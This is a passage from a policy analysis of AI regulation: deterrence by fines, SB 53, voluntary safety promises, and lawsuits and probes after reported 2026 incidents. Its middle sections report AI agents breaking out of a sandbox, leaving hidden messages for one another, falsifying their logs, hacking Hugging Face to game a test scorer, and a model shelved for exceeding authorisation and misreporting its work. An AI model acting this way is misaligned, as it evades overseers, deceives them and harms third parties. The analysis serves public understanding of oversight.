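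Suppose the imaginary developer faces a $1.2 billion fine for a hidden breach and a 50% chance of being punished. Hiding the breach then has an expected cost of $600 million, so the developer does slightly better by reporting it if the fine for a reported breach is $590 million. Either way it loses more than the $500 million it gained, so it does best by not breaking the rule. This depends on the developer believing that the chance of punishment is 50%. If it expects only a 20% chance, hiding the breach has an expected cost of $240 million, and it will break the rule and stay silent.

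### Harm that a company can't pay for

Shavell identified another limit on deterrence in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't fully pay for harm that is larger than its assets, so it has too little reason to prevent such harm.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A $200 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the developer ought to buy the safeguard. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so even if a court were certain to hold it responsible, its own expected loss would be only $50 million, a quarter of what the safeguard costs. Raising the fine for causing a catastrophe to $1 trillion would not change that, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $50 billion.

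Compulsory insurance is a common suggestion, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. It would help with moderately large accidents, but an insurer also has limited assets, and no private insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

A more practical solution is to penalize the developer for omitting the safeguard, without waiting for harm. If the developer saves $200 million by omitting it and has a 50% chance of being punished, a fine of just over $400 million is enough to deter it. The company can afford that fine. SB 53 works this way in principle, since breaking a framework is a violation whether or not it causes harm. But its fines are far too small for a safeguard this expensive, and they apply only if the framework promised the safeguard.

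Even a fine of this kind may not deter a developer close to bankruptcy. If it will fail unless it releases the model first, it has little left to lose. Its executives might still fear a ban or prison, but the AI laws in the table above don't provide for either.

### Why rare catastrophes are different

Conditions at the paper mills were close to ideal for deterrence by fines. The mills measured their discharges every month against numerical limits, and violations were common enough that regulators fined some mills and the others noticed. Shimshack and Ward also regard accidental violations as unusual at a well-maintained mill, so most violations were the kind of choice that Becker's formula describes. An AI catastrophe might instead begin with an honest misjudgement.

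AI developers have few examples to show them how strict a regulator is, because there are only a handful of large developers and the regulators are new. The first substantial fine could therefore strongly affect the other developers, as a fine did among the mills. Until then, each developer has to guess how strict the regulator will be, and one inclined to take risks may well guess too low.

It would also be very hard to tell whether fines were preventing catastrophes. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing one in any year, and fines reduce this by two-thirds. Over nine years, the length of the mill study, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 74% with the fines and 40% without them, so nine years without one would be only weak evidence that the fines worked.

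The findings from mills and workplaces probably apply better to breaches that happen more often and leave a record, such as missed tests, late incident reports and releases without a promised review. Regulators could regularly fine developers for these breaches, publish the fines and track whether the breaches became less common. But a mill's excess discharge is itself the pollution that the regulator wants to prevent, whereas a developer could run every promised test on time and still release a dangerous model because the tests were poor.

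## What has happened when AI developers broke rules or promises?

AI developers have received hardly any fines, so nobody can study how fines affect them the way Shimshack and Ward did for paper mills. The record of voluntary promises is longer, as developers began making them to governments in 2023. California has been suing OpenAI since November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents.

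### Voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine others joined over the next year or so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

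These results don't prove that the companies broke their promises, because a company that guarded its weights carefully but never described how would also score zero. But outsiders often had no way to tell whether a promise had been kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft, which it said it would revise within three months. It published the final version in August, six weeks after releasing a new model, Grok 4.

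A company could also keep this promise by publishing a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of the documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 52%. The grades cover only the text, so a company with a low score may behave better or worse than its framework requires.

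The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest overall grade. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a developer can get around a promise. In March 2025, Google released the model, then its most capable, without the safety report it had promised the White House for each significant release. Google called the release "experimental" and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but those promises carried no penalty. SB 53 might now apply to a release like this because it requires a report at deployment,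 though Google could still argue that people were only testing the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and had not yet required a pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead.

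The racing model predicts this behaviour. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, and the public may be no safer if a rival releases a similar AI model. Still, the pledge was meant for this situation, and it lasted less than three years.

Anthropic announced the change and doesn't seem to have broken any law. In December 2025 it had published a separate document to comply with SB 53, and it described the scaling policy as voluntary. Because the pledge was in the voluntary policy, the company probably didn't need to publish the justification that SB 53 requires for changing a framework. OpenAI also has two documents now. A developer can therefore make ambitious promises in one policy and legally binding ones in another.

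### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that the release broke the law, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

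As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" ability in cybersecurity. For models at that level, its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misuse by customers and against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model that nobody asked for. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI hadn't put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't, and described the framework's wording as ambiguous.

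OpenAI may have intended this meaning from the start, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it after a doubtful case arose, and judged whether its own model met the condition that its interpretation had added. The ambiguity helped OpenAI, as one would expect under a law that penalises a developer for breaking its own framework.

California's Attorney General doesn't seem to have taken any public action on the complaint. In May, OpenAI published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, but it is unclear whether the complaint influenced this.

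Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of compliance with SB 53 either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee in California's Assembly, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed computer environment (a sandbox) that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models ran as many separate agents.

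The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got into its servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

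Mission Local describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, which investigated, thought it was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. In either case, the agents were trying to get a better score on a test that OpenAI had set.

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack, whereas a person made the edits to Grok. OpenAI's unilateral decision came earlier, when it ran very capable models with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it offers customers. Developers have a good reason to do this, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But this leaves the sandbox and monitoring as the main protection for everyone else, and companies such as Hugging Face had no say in whether these were good enough.

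OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. It allowed an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but couldn't cover what OpenAI knew and when. A court would probably care more about that than about how the agents broke out.

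OpenAI's own rules may have required less than one would expect. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability needs safeguards before deployment, but only a "Critical" one also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. If the models in the July test were only High, the framework may have left OpenAI largely free to decide how closely to watch them.

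NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. This would breach company policy only if OpenAI had put the researchers' advice into a policy. Otherwise it would be evidence of carelessness, which SB 53 doesn't directly penalise.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

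Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the attack was reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Falsifying activity logs looks like deception of this kind. OpenAI could answer that it happened during a test, but that defense seems fairly weak because SB 53 excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one tested hacking ability. OpenAI would do better to dispute the catastrophic risk, since an attack on one website fell far short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that agents able to break out, coordinate and hack a well-defended company might next time reach a hospital or a power grid.

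So the state could have argued, though not with certainty, that a report was required. Snow gave his view on 10 August, about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings on the hidden messages and logs. It is unclear how much his office knew then. If it relied on OpenAI's account, it let the company supply the evidence for deciding whether the company had to report.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Wiener has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since moved towards his view. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the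 AI law it once fought*. The duty would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, and nobody would have to estimate catastrophic risk first.

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report, it could still have violated SB 53 by breaking its framework's rules on internal use or by making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

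### California v. OpenAI

California sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first state lawsuit specifically about the cyberattacks. The claims below are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

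The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

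The complaint also alleges that agents attacked databases of widely used computer code and took over parts of OpenAI's own systems with an administrator's powers. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, agents also allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The complaint also mentions sensitive health information in foreign government databases.

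OpenAI supplied the figure of more than 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. But NPR notes that the number is higher than what OpenAI had publicly disclosed or what outside researchers had found.

The state relies on two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a considerable number of people. Here the state must show that the danger outweighs the social value of OpenAI's way of testing.

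The title page of the complaint cites these two laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. For example, if OpenAI's internal policies were part of its SB 53 framework, breaking them could support the claim.

The state's choice of laws affects the size of the penalty. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can count misleading statements by how many people received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled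 a million customers and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, more than enough to deter the imaginary developer in the earlier example.

The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to test models safely. The testing order might matter most, since it could impose specific controls that SB 53 leaves to the developer. Getting it could take a long time. Local governments in California sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

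OpenAI argues that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a method for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. In September, OpenAI promised to disclose such incidents even when their significance was uncertain.

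Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. These disclosures make it harder to blame the attack entirely on OpenAI's culture, as Attorney General Rob Bonta does. But they could also hurt OpenAI, because an escape was easier to foresee if everyone in the industry knew that agents escape. OpenAI's openness since July is a better argument against a heavy penalty than against liability for what happened before.

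California benefits financially from the AI industry, which complicates its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that this dependence doesn't rule out enforcement, though it might make a settlement more attractive.

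### Federal and European investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The news came out one day after leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

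Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC reportedly also plans to make senior executives testify. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to real hacks. He also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

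The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can treat a broken safety promise as deception even if no AI law required the promise. It did this to Everalbum, a small AI developer that ran a photo app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading customers about when it applied the technology and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them, which took away what it had gained.

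The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order against OpenAI or Anthropic could work like a safety framework with much larger fines, but the fines would apply only to breaches after the order was issued.

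The European Union's AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked questions and was assessing the answers.

European regulators first have to establish that the AI Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest this because the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules to the test itself, but will apply them if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened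 with Hugging Face.

This is a sensible policy but an uncertain reading of the law. The Act's exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase was written for planned trials outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox reaches the real world, but its developer didn't plan a trial there. The Commission has another argument that doesn't depend on the escape. Both companies sell other models in Europe and have signed the Code of Practice, so a failure in internal testing could show that they assess risks badly in general. Bloomberg's sources suggest something similar.

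If the Commission loses this argument, European rules would have little effect on models that companies test or use only internally. If it wins, developers will have a strong reason to improve their sandboxes, though the rules would still apply only after a breakout. The Commission also faces political pressure, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

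None of these cases had produced a publicly reported fine, settlement or judgment by early December. The AI developers held no permits, so they could not be penalized in the same way as Cruise, which lost its driverless permits within 22 days of its crash.

### Did rules delay any release?

OpenAI slowed down three times in the months after the attack.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long |
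| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2026 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber ability | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited longer |
| September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Until 1 October |
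| Late September 2026 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was too weak at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

The pauses led to security changes. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. METR and Redwood also reported new weaknesses in October, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

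It is much harder to tell why OpenAI paused. No law directly ordered it to, and SB 53 could have influenced it only through OpenAI's own framework. The August pause is the most likely example of that influence. Once OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be Critical, its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards during development, so training without them might have exposed it to a penalty under SB 53. But OpenAI wrote that rule in April 2025, months before SB 53 became law, and might well have followed it without the law.

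The law is a less likely explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. A model can fail these without posing a catastrophic risk. OpenAI said in November that it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Company policy is therefore the stated reason, and it may be the true one.

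A company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also have delayed the model, because one that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is a bad product. OpenAI sells agents to businesses, which presumably don't want one that deletes files without permission and then denies it.

OpenAI was also under growing public pressure, and by late September it had faced a legislative hearing, a formal investigation by Bonta and criticism from employees across the industry. Bonta announced his investigation after the August pause, so it can't have caused the pause, although OpenAI might have expected an investigation. The Next Web cites the journalist Pranav Dixit's more cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

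The pauses would have been an expensive form of publicity, though. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors might have disliked a missed launch. On the other hand, another public failure could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay of a few weeks.

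OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra one day after California sued it and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive for ending the delay, but OpenAI had probably chosen the date before it knew about the lawsuit. The company also says the model had to pass its strengthened reviews.

Whatever their motive, companies pause voluntarily only if they think their competitive position allows it. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in such a position, and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's revised policy similarly ties pausing to having a significant lead. A developer that is behind has the most to gain from cutting safety, and in these examples only its own choice would stop it.

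### What comparison would isolate the law's effect?

OpenAI's three delays can't show what effect SB 53 had, because nobody can observe what the company would have done that autumn without the law. Comparing states wouldn't help much either. Developers usually release a model across the country at once, so New Yorkers got the same delays as Californians even before New York's law took effect.

Johnson compared employers on either side of the cutoff for press releases. Researchers would struggle to do the same with developers just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, because very few companies train frontier models and hardly any are close to the threshold. There would also be few delayed releases to count. If five developers each made four releases a year, and the law doubled the share they delayed from 10% to 20%, researchers would see four delays a year instead of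 two, a difference that could easily be chance.

A better comparison would be between the promises in each developer's framework, which SB 53 enforces, and those in its blog posts, voluntary policies and agreements with governments. Researchers could list the checkable promises of each kind and record how many each company kept before and after January 2026. If companies kept 70% of both kinds in 2025, then 90% of the enforceable promises and 80% of the rest in 2026, the law's effect would be about ten percentage points. The ten-point rise in the rest would be due to other causes, including the publicity after July.

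This method compares each company with itself, so differences in culture or wealth matter less. But the researchers would need more than 250 promises of each kind in each year to distinguish a ten-point effect from chance, and more still if promises from the same company tend to be kept or broken together. Companies could also distort the comparison by moving difficult promises out of the framework, so the researchers would have to keep the 2025 list fixed and count deleted promises separately from kept ones.

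Internal records could provide more direct evidence on this question. Whenever a review changed a release, the developer could record what the reviewers found, which policy or law they relied on, and what the company would otherwise have done. It would have to do so at the time, because it might later attribute the change to its own conscience or to a regulator, depending on its audience. Illinois's auditors could ask for such records starting in 2028. Until somebody collects them, outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but not whether anyone involved mentioned the law.

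## Which developers do the rules fail to reach?

Regulators can easily reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have offices in California, customers in Europe and a lot to lose. But the unilateralist's curse depends on the least careful developer, which may be somewhere else. Suppose a rule gives four of the five developers in the earlier example an independent second approver but misses the fifth. The chance that at least one releases a harmful system falls from 41% to about 14%, compared with 5% if the rule covers all five. If the fifth is also careless, with a 30% chance of misjudging the system, the chance of a harmful release is about 33%.

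A rule that reaches only some developers is still useful if it covers the companies whose models become dangerous first. If the other developers need a year to catch up, hospitals, banks and governments can use that year to prepare.

### Developers below the thresholds

Few companies disclose how much computing they use, so nobody knows exactly how many models exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projected in 2025 that there would be about 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted over 30 models above the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25.

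California's revenue threshold leaves out some well-funded companies. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would narrow this gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer would need a framework once it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so a company with no revenue would still be exempt.

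A developer can also build a capable model with much less computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, using 37 billion parameters for each piece. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per piece of text, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of California's threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which is called distillation. SB 53's definition doesn't mention distillation.

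A fixed computing threshold misses more developers over time because training methods improve. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 3.5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after two. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

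The rules may require very little even of a developer above both thresholds. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls xAI's framework under SB 53 "barebones" and sees no realistic way for California to demand a better one.

### Copied weights, foreign companies and armies

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov reported doing this to a 70-billion-parameter Meta model in 30 minutes on a single chip. It is unclear whether SB 53 would count the computing power Meta used in the original training towards the total of a developer who did this. Even if it did, the developer would almost certainly be too small to need a framework, and the state would have to identify them before it could enforce the law.

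Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. The lag may have changed since then, and open models may do better on tests than in real work. But if the lag is between three months and a year, controls on closed models delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only about that long.

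Foreign developers can deny that a law applies to them. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't cover it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

China and South Korea have rules of their own. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is closer to advance approval than anything in SB 53, but the assessment mostly concerns forbidden content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of certain advanced systems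 trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks, monitor for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

Military use is mostly exempt. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's law exclude it, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion. A defence ministry could therefore decide alone to run a dangerous model, and none of these laws would restrain it.

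### Washington against the states

American developers could also escape the state laws if the federal government overrides (preempts) them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to override the laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

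The order couldn't repeal any state law, so the Justice Department had to go to court. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department alleged that the law breached the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies discriminate to avoid unequal results, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had ruled.

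The White House also wrote to Utah's Senate in February to oppose a bill similar to SB 53, calling it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Federal pressure may have weakened state rules without a court victory, though Colorado's governor had already wanted a narrower law and bills fail for many reasons.

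In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power. In November the Justice Department announced a broader task force, which took over the open matters and staff of an earlier one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group will also coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI.

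Only Congress can settle the matter by statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on the leading proposal, which has steadily become more favorable to state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Probable effect on SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Overridden |
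| FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 | New obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Overridden |
| Trahan's outline of 19 November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Survives where it is stricter |

Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts as targets of the July version, even though the phrase "new obligations" might seem to spare existing laws. But that version preserves generally applicable laws, so California could still sue under consumer-protection and nuisance law, as in the case its Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

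Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The current bill expires in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from then, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they will probably need Trump's signature.

### The White House Accord

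On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to set up internal controls, have a team check that they work, hire an independent outside evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge. The accord goes further than SB 53, which requires neither an outside evaluator nor a board committee.

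The accord is one page long and carries no legal penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common auditor or standard tests. An outside evaluator checks the controls, but developers can release without its approval. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken promise as deception.

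The accord also binds only developers that choose to join. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, and no Chinese developer is a party. The company most likely to release something reckless is presumably among the least likely to join, or to comply if it did.

### One national rule or many state rules?

The technology industry's main argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

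Most of those 131 laws are unrelated to frontier models. The three state laws on frontier models have nearly the same transparency requirements, although Illinois also requires an outside audit. No small business trains a model with 10^26 operations. The cost argument is therefore stronger for rules on chatbots or hiring tools than for safety frameworks.

Bullock makes a better case for federal law. The federal government has far more technical staff and experience with complicated rules than any state. It could set minimum standards for frameworks, license auditors and ban conflicts of interest, whereas Illinois's law gives officials no explicit power to write rules for its audits.

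Only the federal government is likely to get the power to stop a model nationwide. It has already used export controls for this purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock considers the legal basis questionable, and Anthropic got no hearing. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, and breaking an order could cost it $10 million a day.

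The main argument for state rules is that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. Bullock thinks the June draft would have done more harm than good despite its safety provisions, because it would have blocked stronger laws that states might pass by 2029. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill the White House opposed, calls three years "a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

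A federal minimum that lets states go further seems the safest choice for preventing unilateral deployment. Developers usually release one model across the country, so the strictest state's rules benefit everyone. A law that replaced the state rules could also leave a gap, since the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its most important regulations. With a federal minimum, companies would still face some differences between states, and someone would have to decide which law is "more protective" when, for example, one requires faster reports and the other requires better audits.

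### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Companies do sometimes move in response to a state's rules, as Uber did when it took its cars to Arizona within days of California's order. Moving would help an AI developer less, because SB 53 would probably still apply while the developer served Californians, and the developer would also have to persuade its researchers to move.

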